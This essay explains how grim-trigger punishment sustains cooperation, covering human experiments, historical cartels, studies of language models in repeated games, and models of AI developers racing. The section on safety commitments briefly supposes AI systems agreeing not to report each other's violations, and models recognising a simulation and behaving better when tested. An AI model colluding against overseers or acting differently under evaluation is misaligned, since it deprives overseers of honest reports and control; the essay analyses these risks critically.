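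This suggests that people learn whether to trust a new partner and start cooperating, but then protect that cooperation with a fairly rigid conditional rule, more from habit than from learning. Backhaus and Breitmoser found something similar when they estimated how much a player stood to gain by cooperating at each point. The gain explained most of the variation between experiments in first-round cooperation, but little of the variation in later rounds. People do not appear to adjust their punishments to the temptation those punishments are meant to deter, although the equilibrium theory of grim trigger implies that they should.

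The model also shows why similar groups can end up with very different rates of cooperation. When δ is only slightly above the risk threshold, opening with cooperation and opening with defection pay about equally well, so chance results in a few early games can lead a whole group towards one or the other. In one such case, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated groups of 14 people for 10,000 games. Cooperation rates in the middle 90 per cent of groups ranged from zero to 79 per cent. They warn against drawing conclusions from experiments with only a few sessions under such conditions.

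The evidence covers only games in which players see each other's moves correctly. The experiment with errors suggests that people consider more past rounds when they can't see moves correctly, so a rule based on only one round may predict their choices less well in those games.

### Making it costly to change course

A grim-trigger player commits to a plan before the game starts. Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, tested what happens when departing from a plan is expensive. Their subjects wrote sets of if–then rules that chose their moves, such as "if we both cooperated last round, cooperate". They had ten minutes to do this before the first game and could revise the rules for free before each later one. In one treatment they could also change the rules for free during a game, while in the other each change during a game cost 250 points, five times the most a player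 could earn in a round.

Games lasted 50 rounds on average. In the first five games, subjects cooperated 36 per cent of the time when changing strategy was free and 23 per cent when it was costly. In the later games, cooperation rose to 57 per cent when changes were free but only to 27 per cent when they were costly. Romero and Rosokha conclude that people need to experiment within a game to learn to cooperate.

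The costs seem to have done more to keep players from abandoning a bad start than to help them. In theory, they might have helped, because a threat is easier to believe when the player would find it hard to back out. But the partners could not see each other's rules, so nobody could use the cost to make a threat convincing. The analysis also included only 74 people.

The result does not fit well with the model in which only first-round play changes. One difference is the length of the games. In half the sessions that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder studied, games averaged fewer than seven rounds, which left players little time to try something new with the same partner. Over 50 rounds, a pair stuck in mutual defection has much more to gain from one player trying to cooperate.

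### A railway cartel's price wars

Firms meet the same rivals for years, with far more money at stake. In *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), the economist Robert Porter studied one of the best-documented cartels, the Joint Executive Committee. This group of American railways set rates in the 1880s for freight, mostly grain, from Chicago to the Atlantic coast, which was then legal. The cartel gave each railway a share of the traffic, but actual shares also varied with demand, so a railway that lost business could not be sure that a rival had secretly cut its rates.

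Porter used weekly prices and shipments from 1880 to 1886 to estimate when the railways were cooperating and when they were in a price war. Prices were about two-thirds higher in cooperative periods, and shipments about a third lower. The cartel recovered from several price wars, whereas under grim trigger the first would never have ended. When new railways entered the market, the cartel gave them a share of the traffic instead of fighting them indefinitely.

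Green and Porter's theory of temporary price wars predicts this pattern. But we can't tell from prices and quantities whether the railways decided in advance how long a war would last, as the theory assumes, or fought until they negotiated a truce.

### The sugar refiners' meetings

Records of what cartel members said to each other are better evidence on that point. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), David Genesove and Wallace Mullin used notes from meetings of the Sugar Institute, which included nearly all American cane sugar refiners from the late 1920s until 1936. The Institute made the refiners' terms of business uniform and public so that secret discounts would be easier to detect, but it did not fix prices or output.

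The refiners met weekly, and much of their discussion was about what counted as cheating. A refiner could explain an unusual sale before the others took it for a price cut, and the group could adapt its rules when someone found a practice the rules did not cover. Grim trigger requires players to agree beforehand on what counts as a defection, but the refiners kept working that out at their meetings.

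Genesove and Mullin found that refiners in this cartel did cheat, but that cheating provoked only limited retaliation. Punishment wasn't permanent, and it wasn't automatic either, because the refiners first had to decide whether anyone had cheated.

Two cartels are a small sample, and probably a biased one. A cartel that punished its first offender forever would have left economists only a short record to study. A cartel whose members all feared permanent punishment might never have had to use it, and its steady high prices would look much the same to outsiders whatever threat sustained them.

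## Could AI systems hold one another to commitments?

Language models can cooperate in repeated games and retaliate against defection, but their behavior varies too much between models, versions and prompts for other AI systems to rely on it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text. To have a model play, researchers send it a prompt with the rules and the moves so far, and ask for its next move. During the game, the model can adapt only through in-context learning from this record of moves.

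A model might follow a fixed conditional rule, such as tit for tat, or adapt to each partner. It might also reproduce strategies from its training text, which includes decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma.

### How language models play

Early results were mixed. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 seemed to play grim trigger. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired it with a simple program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, even when the researchers relabelled the options.

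GPT-4's continued defection was not necessarily punishment, since defecting also earned the most points against a program that cooperated from round 2 whatever GPT-4 did. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3, which a player with a fixed grim-trigger rule would not have done.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which models made nearly 32,000 moves against each other and against classic strategies, including grim trigger. With the payoffs they used (5, 3, 1 and 0), grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ, the chance of another round, is at least 1/2. As that chance fell from 90 to 75 to 25 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85, 77 and 2 per cent of the time, roughly in line with the theory. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 88, 87 and 96 per cent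 of the time. It cooperated most in the one tournament where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and less cooperative players soon eliminated it.

In the last tournament, which had a 90 per cent chance of another round, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined the other two. The table compares the three models with the averages given earlier for experienced people.

| Chance of cooperating after | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | People |
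|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual cooperation** | 99% | 99.6% | 99% | 97% |
| **Being cheated** | 9% | 47% | 63% | 33% |
| **Cheating** | 16% | 32% | 65% | 38% |
| **Mutual defection** | 15% | 16% | 40% | 4% |

Gemini came closest to grim trigger, but it returned to cooperation too often to be following that strategy. It also seems to have adapted somewhat to its opponents. In an earlier tournament it cooperated 3 per cent of the time after being cheated, and this rose to 11 per cent when the researchers kept reintroducing a player that moved at random.

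The models also wrote a reason for each move, and often mentioned how long the game might last or what strategy the opponent might be using. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the models were reasoning and not just recalling. But the reasons did not always fit the moves. GPT-4o mini once noted the 75 per cent chance that the game would end and cooperated anyway, to build trust. The prompts used the standard payoffs and the letters C and D, so a model could easily have recognised the game. Each tournament ran only once.

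Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, using neutral letters to label the moves. Most of the cooperation games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds. The results for three of the models show how much the models differed.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
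|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall cooperation** | 72% | 56% | 1.5% |
| **After the other cooperated** | 93% | 78% | 2% |
| **After the other defected** | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| **In the last round** | 57% | 0% | Under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation collapsed in the last round, which suggests that it took the known end of the game into account. Claude Opus 4.6 may have been following a rule of cooperating with cooperators regardless of the round. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that it may simply not have applied backward induction.

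Affonso also compares the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger because they almost never cooperated immediately after a defection, but tit for tat would produce the same result. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to check whether a model resumes cooperating after its opponent does. Comparisons between models are also rough, because the nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition, while the other sixteen also played each other.

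### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to changes in the stakes. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool holds less than 120 units at the end, there is a probability p that the players lose everything they kept. Each player keeps 20 units if all pay equal shares of the target, and an average of 40(1−p) if nobody pays, so the group should aim for the target only if p is above 1/2.

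Four of the five models paid about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk, although this cost them money and helped nobody, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. A prompt stating that only the player's own final payoff mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's payment at zero risk from 18 units to 0.3, but the model still paid about 20 at a risk of 10 per cent. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which plan had the better payoff at each level of risk, yet this hardly affected what they paid.

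The title slightly overstates the case, because the models did respond to their partners. In games with partners who always paid the same amount, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what four of the models paid, while the level of risk explained at most 5 per cent. If a player had always chosen the best response, risk would have explained half of it. These models seem to pay an equal share by default and adjust in simple ways to what others do, such as stopping once the pool is full.

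### Separating rules, adaptation and recall

Most of these results have more than one possible explanation. Researchers can narrow these down by changing one feature of the game at a time.

| Change to the game | If the model follows a fixed rule | If it adapts to incentives and partners | If it recalls familiar play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rename the moves** | No change | No change | May change, if the names prompted the recall |
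| **Multiply all payoffs by the same number** | No change | No change | May change, if the numbers look unfamiliar |
| **Make cheating profitable despite punishment** | No change | Cooperation falls | Depends on the version it recalls |
| **Switch the opponent's strategy during the game** | Same reaction to the same moves | Reaction changes as evidence builds up | Depends on the strategy it recalls |

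A model that recalls tit for tat and applies it consistently also follows a fixed rule, so these tests cannot fully separate the two. The difference matters mainly in situations the training text does not cover, where a recalled strategy may fail.

Renaming the moves is the easiest control but the weakest, because a model may still recognise the game from its payoffs. Multiplying the payoffs reveals more. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five models played 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves, with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The incentives were identical at every scale, but cooperation changed in all five models. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37 to 45 per cent.

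In most of these games, a player's moves did not exactly match any of the four textbook strategies that Han and colleagues considered. Grim trigger was not among the four. Neither a stable rule nor a calculation from incentives explains this well. The prompts told a story about a criminal interrogation and described each player as cooperative or selfish, which may have made the models more erratic.

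Changing the actual incentives would be a better test of adaptation. At δ = 0.4, for example, raising T from 4 to 5 makes cooperation impossible to sustain. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 and found little effect on cooperation between fixed partners. But the threshold for sustaining cooperation with their payoffs was 0.5, so even a player who understood the incentives perfectly would have had no reason to change. Payne and Alloui-Cros did cross the threshold, and Gemini responded, but it could have learned from textbooks that cooperation fails when the future is short.

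Evidence on unfamiliar opponents is more limited. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, presented the moves as colours and compared five small open models with people from an earlier experiment. People cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners kept changing. Most of the models cooperated about as much, or more, when partners changed, which suggests they were following a default rather than responding to the situation, but each condition seems to have been run only once. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, switched the opponent's strategy during the game. They recruited only ten people for comparison, and their paper gives conflicting accounts of whether models or people adjusted faster.

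### Erased memory and replaced versions

A grim-trigger player has to store only one bit, but a software agent can lose even that when a session ends. Suppose that after each round, both players lose their records with probability m and then start cooperating again. Punishment lasts only as long as the records do, so the threat of punishment deters defection if δ(1−m) ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.9, this holds even if they lose their records after up to 63 per cent of rounds. Random erasure also has the advantage of ending punishments that began with an accident.

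Predictable erasure does more harm to cooperation. If both players know that a session lasts ten rounds and that nothing carries over to the next, backward induction applies to each session separately, even if they will meet a thousand times. They can avoid this by keeping a record outside the models, if both trust it.

When a session ends, a model that learns only from its prompt loses both the threat of punishment and everything it has learned about its partner, so it must risk trusting a stranger again each time.

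In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how memory affects cooperation in seven open models. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, and saw a record of between 0 and 80 previous rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated more when they saw one previous round than when they saw none. Gemma 3 12B's cooperation rate, for example, rose from 3 to 100 per cent.

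Longer records did not always help. Five of the models still cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 rounds on record, but Mistral-7B fell from 100 to 85 per cent and GPT-OSS-20B from 99 to 21 per cent. Across the four games, cooperation declined with longer records in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In one game, the researchers kept the two most recent of the 80 recorded rounds and replaced the rest with invented cooperation, and much of the lost cooperation returned. The old defections seem to have reduced cooperation more than the length of the record did. A complete record can work like grim trigger's permanent bit, because it keeps showing an old defection to a player who might otherwise have stopped responding to it.

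Developers also replace models with new versions, which may behave differently. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash.

Replacing a system with a new version weakens its threat of permanent punishment, whether the new version is more or less forgiving. If the new version ignores old defections, the punishment ends early. If it always defects, cooperation would have ended anyway, so a player who defected before the replacement has lost less. If v is the chance of replacement after each round, sustaining cooperation requires roughly δ(1−v) ≥ 1/3 in both cases.

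Replacing an AI system with a new version also misleads adaptive learners, because they are slow to notice when a partner they have long trusted starts to cheat. Learners can avoid this mistake by treating every new version as a stranger, but then they discard useful evidence when nothing important has changed.

### Copies and uncertain identity

Two copies of a model with identical prompts and no randomness always make the same move as each other, so they can get 3 each or 1 each but cannot cheat each other. They may cooperate without any threat, but this is a poor guide to how they would treat a different model. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk games, groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed nothing in the last round, replaced one of the six players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

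Copies also change how well a threat deters cheating. Suppose a developer runs 100 copies, each with a different partner, and all the partners stop cooperating permanently as soon as any copy cheats. If one copy cheats, the developer gains 1 and then loses 200 in every later round, so the threat works even at δ = 0.005. But copies share dispositions, so if one finds a reason to cheat, the others may well do the same. If all 100 cheat in the same round, the developer gains 100 and the threshold returns to 1/3. Collective punishment also makes accidents more damaging. With a 1 per cent error rate, at least one of the 100 copies defects by accident in about 63 per cent of rounds, so all cooperation would soon end.

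If copies of an AI system have similar instructions, partners can learn about them faster by pooling their experience. An opponent looking for weaknesses can also learn faster this way, and can use a trick that works on one copy against all the others.

Punishment also requires knowing who cheated, and a software agent may be able to come back under a new name. Even a permanent punishment then cannot hurt the agent more than switching identities would. If strangers cooperate with newcomers immediately, the agent loses nothing by changing its name and can cheat in every round. The others can respond by refusing to cooperate with any newcomer for a trial period, although honest newcomers have to go through it too. With one trial round, an agent that cheats and changes its name gains 1 and then loses 2 in the next round, so it does not benefit from cheating if δ is at least 1/2.

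Even with reliable records, language models cooperate less with changing partners. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved. The models achieved 59 per cent with a fixed partner. With a new partner in each round, they achieved 32 per cent when they could see the partner's recent moves, and 23 per cent when they could also see how the partner's previous partners had behaved. They did better when someone else enforced the agreement. They achieved 70 per cent when they could hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, and 80 per cent when they could sign binding contracts to pay each other depending on what they did.

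### Program equilibrium

Unlike people, software agents may also be able to show each other their code. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium in 2004, building on similar work by others. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move.

The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Because the punishment comes in the same round as the offence, cooperation doesn't depend on memory, patience or future rounds, and it holds even when the players know which round is the last.

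A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile, because a single extra space in one copy makes both players defect. One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate, by Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, and neither can be exploited.

Another alternative is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its response. When two of these programs meet, the ε keeps them from simulating each other forever. The chain of simulations ends after 1/ε steps on average, and both cooperate. A program that always defects against this one gets 1 + 3ε on average, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating if ε is below 2/3.

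Program equilibrium has its own folk theorem, which allows the same wide range of payoffs as the one for repeated games, so the players still have to agree on an outcome.

Neural networks are poorly suited to all three programs. The code that runs a network is short, and the network's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numerical settings that nobody can yet read as a set of rules. Proving how a large model will behave in every relevant situation is far beyond current methods. Developers also have commercial and security reasons to keep the settings secret.

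Checking that two models are identical is much easier, but their behaviour also depends on their prompts, tools and stored records, and every update breaks the match. Exact matching is therefore most practical between copies from the same developer, whereas commitments are hardest to secure between rivals. Simulating the other model requires access to it and confidence that the same model will later act. Simulation also fails if the model can recognise it and behave better during the test.

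Developers could use a weaker form of the idea, in which an outside inspector tests each system and certifies which version is running. The players would then rely on the inspector instead of a proof.

### From games to safety commitments

These methods can sustain harmful cooperation as well as beneficial cooperation, so what AI systems agree to matters more as they get better at holding each other to agreements. Pricing algorithms that keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. AI systems that agreed not to report each other's violations would be cooperating against the people responsible for overseeing them, and a threat of permanent punishment could enforce that agreement as well as it could enforce a safety commitment.

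Doing well in a matrix game is also weak evidence that a system would keep a safety commitment. The prompt lists every move and its payoff, and the system receives an accurate record of what the other player did. Suppose an AI system managing a training run has committed to stop if a safety test fails. It would have to recognise an ambiguous result as a failure, with no label on the forbidden option and perhaps under instructions to finish quickly. The models in the collective-risk game often failed to act on the better plan even after identifying it. Huynh and colleagues cite a study of AI-race games in which models could recall the rules correctly but calculated expected payoffs poorly.

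A system that passed much more realistic tests would still depend on its developer, who can change its instructions, erase its records or replace it, so its commitments can be no more reliable than the developer's.

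## Could the threat of a renewed race keep AI developers to a safe pace?

The threat of a renewed race can work if disaster is likely enough that developers would rather all go slowly than all race, and if each would soon notice the other speeding up. These conditions come from recent models of two firms developing a dangerous technology, which differ from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in several ways.

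A developer that speeds up keeps the capabilities it has gained, whereas a player who defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma starts the next round with no advantage. The developer may keep its lead, and the profits that come with it, long after its rival has started racing too.

A disaster would also end the game for everyone, and its likelihood depends on how the players behave. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each round of mutual defection carries a 20 per cent chance of ending the game. Permanent mutual defection is then worth 3.6 instead of 10. This makes the threat harsher, but the player who carries it out faces the same danger as the cheat.

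*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) combines two older kinds of model. In the patent-race models of around 1980, each firm decided once how much to invest in research. Later versions let firms watch and respond to each other's progress, but research did not endanger anyone. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added the danger in 2016, with a model in which AI developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed.

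Self-interest can favour restraint even in a one-off game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. Both pause if they think a catastrophe would be severe enough. But if they are nearly level, they usually race, because each worries more about the other reaching superintelligence first than about catastrophe. Repeated interaction could help, since a state that can respond quickly has less to fear from a rival's head start.

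### When firms prefer pacing to racing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below it. Once either firm's capability is above it, disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disaster strikes. A hazard of 0.8 means a 55 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time. Two firms that start level with the threshold can avoid all risk by pacing, which means developing at speed g.

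A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. The firm discounts future profits at rate r, so a firm with a higher r is less patient. The examples below use α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, and assume that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so permanent pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times the current rate of profit. If both race, their profits grow at 1 but they face the hazard λ, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ) times that rate. Both firms are therefore better off racing together than pacing together if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here.

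The cutoff is higher for a leading firm whose rival will race whatever the leader does. By slowing to the safe pace, the leader gives up 2 × 0.5 = 1 in profit growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. The leader therefore gains from slowing down only if λ is above (1−g)α, which is 1 here. The two cutoffs divide the possible hazards into three regions.

| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which is an equilibrium? |
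|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

In these equilibria, the firms respond only to their current positions, not to how they got there. In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can achieve this alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader on the threshold and a rival slightly behind, using a hazard that rises with distance above the threshold. If the rival will race forever, a leader that paces until the rival catches up earns 0.340, while one that races immediately earns 0.345. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depends on which equilibrium the players expect.

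Whether the threat works also depends on where the firms start. If they are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety work to catch up means a long period of danger without growth, so they prefer to keep racing. Even the equilibrium that supports pacing does not lead them to a safe pace from that starting point.

Patience matters less here than in the prisoner's dilemma, because neither cutoff depends on the discount rate r when the hazard is constant. Patience makes firms more willing to keep a safe pace only if the hazard increases as they get further ahead of safety, since patient firms give more weight to dangers that come later in a race.

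### Grim trigger between developers

Fudenberg and Koh also apply grim trigger directly, with both firms pacing until either departs from the safe path and then both racing forever. They prove that permanent pacing can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome exactly when each firm prefers it to permanent mutual racing, at every capability level the firms will pass through. With the profits used here, that condition is a hazard of at least 0.5.

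No equilibrium can do better than one backed by the threat of a renewed race. A firm can always race, and its rival can go no faster than full speed, so the firm is sure of earning at least what it would earn if both raced. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, which makes it the harshest credible punishment, like permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma. A firm that breaks away gains no lead, because its rival sees the change and matches it at once.

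The proof assumes that the hazard λ never exceeds (1−g)α, however far the firms get ahead of safety. This makes the threat to race credible. When its rival is racing, a firm lowers the logarithm of its profit by at least α for each unit of capability it forgoes, and reduces its accumulated hazard by at most λ/(1−g). If α = 2 and g = 0.5, then at a hazard of 0.8 the firm would lose at least 2 to avoid at most 1.6, so it races. At 1.2 it could avoid up to 2.4, and might slow down instead of punishing. But at that hazard each firm would pace even if the other never retaliated, so grim trigger is most useful when the danger is moderate.

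A firm that joins a race also adds no danger if it follows its rival without overtaking, because only the leader's capability creates risk in this model. The two firms might still want to call the race off together, which is the renegotiation problem again. At a hazard of 0.8, the model's formulas imply that two firms with equal capability would both gain by stopping, waiting for safety to catch up and then pacing, but only during the first 0.1 units of time after they leave the threshold. After that, both would rather keep racing, so the prospect of a truce would weaken the threat only if the firms could agree to one that quickly.

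The threat can also sustain cooperation that carries a higher risk of disaster than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in the middle region, if r + λ is less than α, both firms can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns racing while the other waits. If either firm breaks the pattern, both race permanently. The firms in the example are too impatient for this arrangement, but firms with r = 1.2 facing a hazard of 0.6 could sustain it.

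### How long can a firm race in secret?

Developers build models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice a faster pace for some time. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay with a fixed lag, L. A new capability becomes visible, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only after this lag. A firm can therefore race for L units of time before its rival responds.

With a hazard of 0.8, the firm can work out whether secret racing pays as follows.

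1. Pacing is worth 0.4, as before.
2. While the rival is still pacing, the firm's profit grows by 2 from its own progress and shrinks by 0.5 because of the rival's. After discounting at 3 and allowing for the hazard, its expected profit declines at a rate of 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3.
3. Once the rival finds out and races too, the rate becomes 3 − 2 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8.
4. Let s be e^(−2.3L), the factor by which expected discounted profit has shrunk by the time the rival responds. Secret racing is then worth (1−s)/2.3 + s/2.8.
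5. This equals 0.4 when s is 0.448, which gives L = 0.35.

The threat works only if the lag is shorter than this, because with a longer lag the firm does better by racing secretly than by pacing. At a hazard of 0.6, the rates in steps 2 and 3 fall to 2.1 and 2.6, s must be 0.832, and the longest lag at which the threat works is only 0.09.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
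| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

These figures are in the model's units of time, not months or years. If one unit were a year, firms with r = 3 would value next year's profit at only 5 per cent of this year's, and most companies are far more patient than that. The useful result is that the longest workable lag falls steeply as the hazard falls. Reducing the hazard by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, cuts the lag by three-quarters. Developers who think their technology is only moderately dangerous therefore need much faster detection than those who are very worried.

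Patience now matters even with a constant hazard. At a hazard of 0.8, the longest lag falls from 0.35 to 0.20 if r is 5 and rises to 0.82 if r is 1.5.

A delay in detecting cheating does more damage here than in an ordinary repeated game, where the cheat's advantage ends when the punishment begins. A firm that races secretly for 0.35 units of time gets 0.175 units of capability ahead. Its rival then races at the same speed and never closes the gap, so the firm's profits stay 19 per cent higher than if both had started the race level.

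*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two governments that agree to pause until a review date. Without monitoring, each does better by secretly advancing. The later cheating is discovered, the less the penalty deters it, because the cheating government discounts future penalties and a disaster may come first. Later discovery therefore requires more intensive monitoring to compensate, but a government will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from mutual restraint.

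Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the detection lag by letting outside evaluators follow their unreleased work. Quick detection makes pacing possible, but firms may still race, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in their model.

### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that each advance at full speed until they stop. A firm that stops can never restart, so neither can threaten to resume racing. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than from having it, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they can go on earning from what they have built.

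If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, rational firms can coordinate without the threat of a renewed race. Suppose the technology has become dangerous enough that each firm would stop if its rival did. Either firm can then safely stop first, because it can foresee that the other will follow. This reasoning is backward induction, which rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end but here leads both firms to stop.

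Slow detection weakens this reasoning because the firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out. In the paper's main numerical example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, r is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. Stopping together is worth 10 times the current rate of profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 times, and stopping while the rival races forever is worth 0.74 times. If a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to discover that its rival has stopped, racing forever is an equilibrium even though both firms are rational.

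Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may be facing a rival that would never stop. They use "trust" to mean a firm's belief that its rival is rational, and find three zones.

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster.
- With medium trust, rational firms may all stop immediately or may all race forever.
- With high trust, racing forever becomes less likely as trust rises. Doubling the odds that the rival is rational cuts the upper limit on its probability by three-quarters.

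A small doubt about the other player made cooperation possible in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, but a similar doubt destroys it here because the rival might be committed to racing.

Faster detection can move firms from medium trust to low trust. Suppose there are only 9 rational rivals for every 100 that never stop. If a firm stops and its rival does not follow, the firm gets 0.74 instead of the 1.18 it would get by racing, a loss of 0.44. Stopping is worthwhile only if the gain from stopping against a rational rival, multiplied by 0.09, is more than 0.44.

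Two firms can stop racing at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. If they agree to stop together, each is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting for this confirmation, so it gains less by honouring the agreement. But faster news also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival follows sooner.

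| Average time to detect a stop | Weighted gain from stopping together instead of waiting to check | Weighted gain from stopping first instead of racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.09 | Stopping together is possible, but so is racing forever |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Every equilibrium races until disaster |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.46 | Stopping first can pay, so some restraint is certain |

Only gains above 0.44 are enough. With an average detection time of 1, neither way of stopping works, although stopping together worked when detection took longer. At 0.5, stopping first becomes only just worthwhile, and the probability that two rational firms still race forever could be as high as 90 per cent.

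In the later paper, by contrast, shorter lags always make pacing easier. Its firms know that both are rational, and either can resume racing if the other cheats, so slowing down is less risky. A partial improvement in monitoring is therefore most likely to backfire when developers distrust each other and cannot easily resume racing.

### Do people punish, imitate or try to catch up?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 341 people play a race online in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average length of nine rounds.

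A player choosing Safe earned 1 if the other also chose Safe and 0.6 otherwise. A player choosing Unsafe earned 2.4 against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. A winner, or a player who tied, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the treatment. These rules give the following expected earnings in a nine-round race.

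| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always choose Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both always choose Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **One Unsafe choice against a player who is always Safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a player who never responds, and that player then earns only 8.6. A losing player also has little reason to be careful, because the setback never affects a player who finishes behind.

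Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and neither held. People chose Unsafe about equally often with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment later, and the paper is inconsistent about whether people were more or less cautious in it.

The clearest other pattern in the data was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if the other player had just done so. The other player's Unsafe choice raised the odds by about 80 per cent when the two were about level and the player's own last choice had been Safe. This could be punishment, imitation or an attempt to keep up, since all three would lead to the same choice. It does not look much like grim trigger, because a player using it would keep choosing Unsafe after the other player returned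 to Safe. People's own previous choice had no clear effect once the analysis allowed for the other player's choice and the gap between them.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The statistical models also left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

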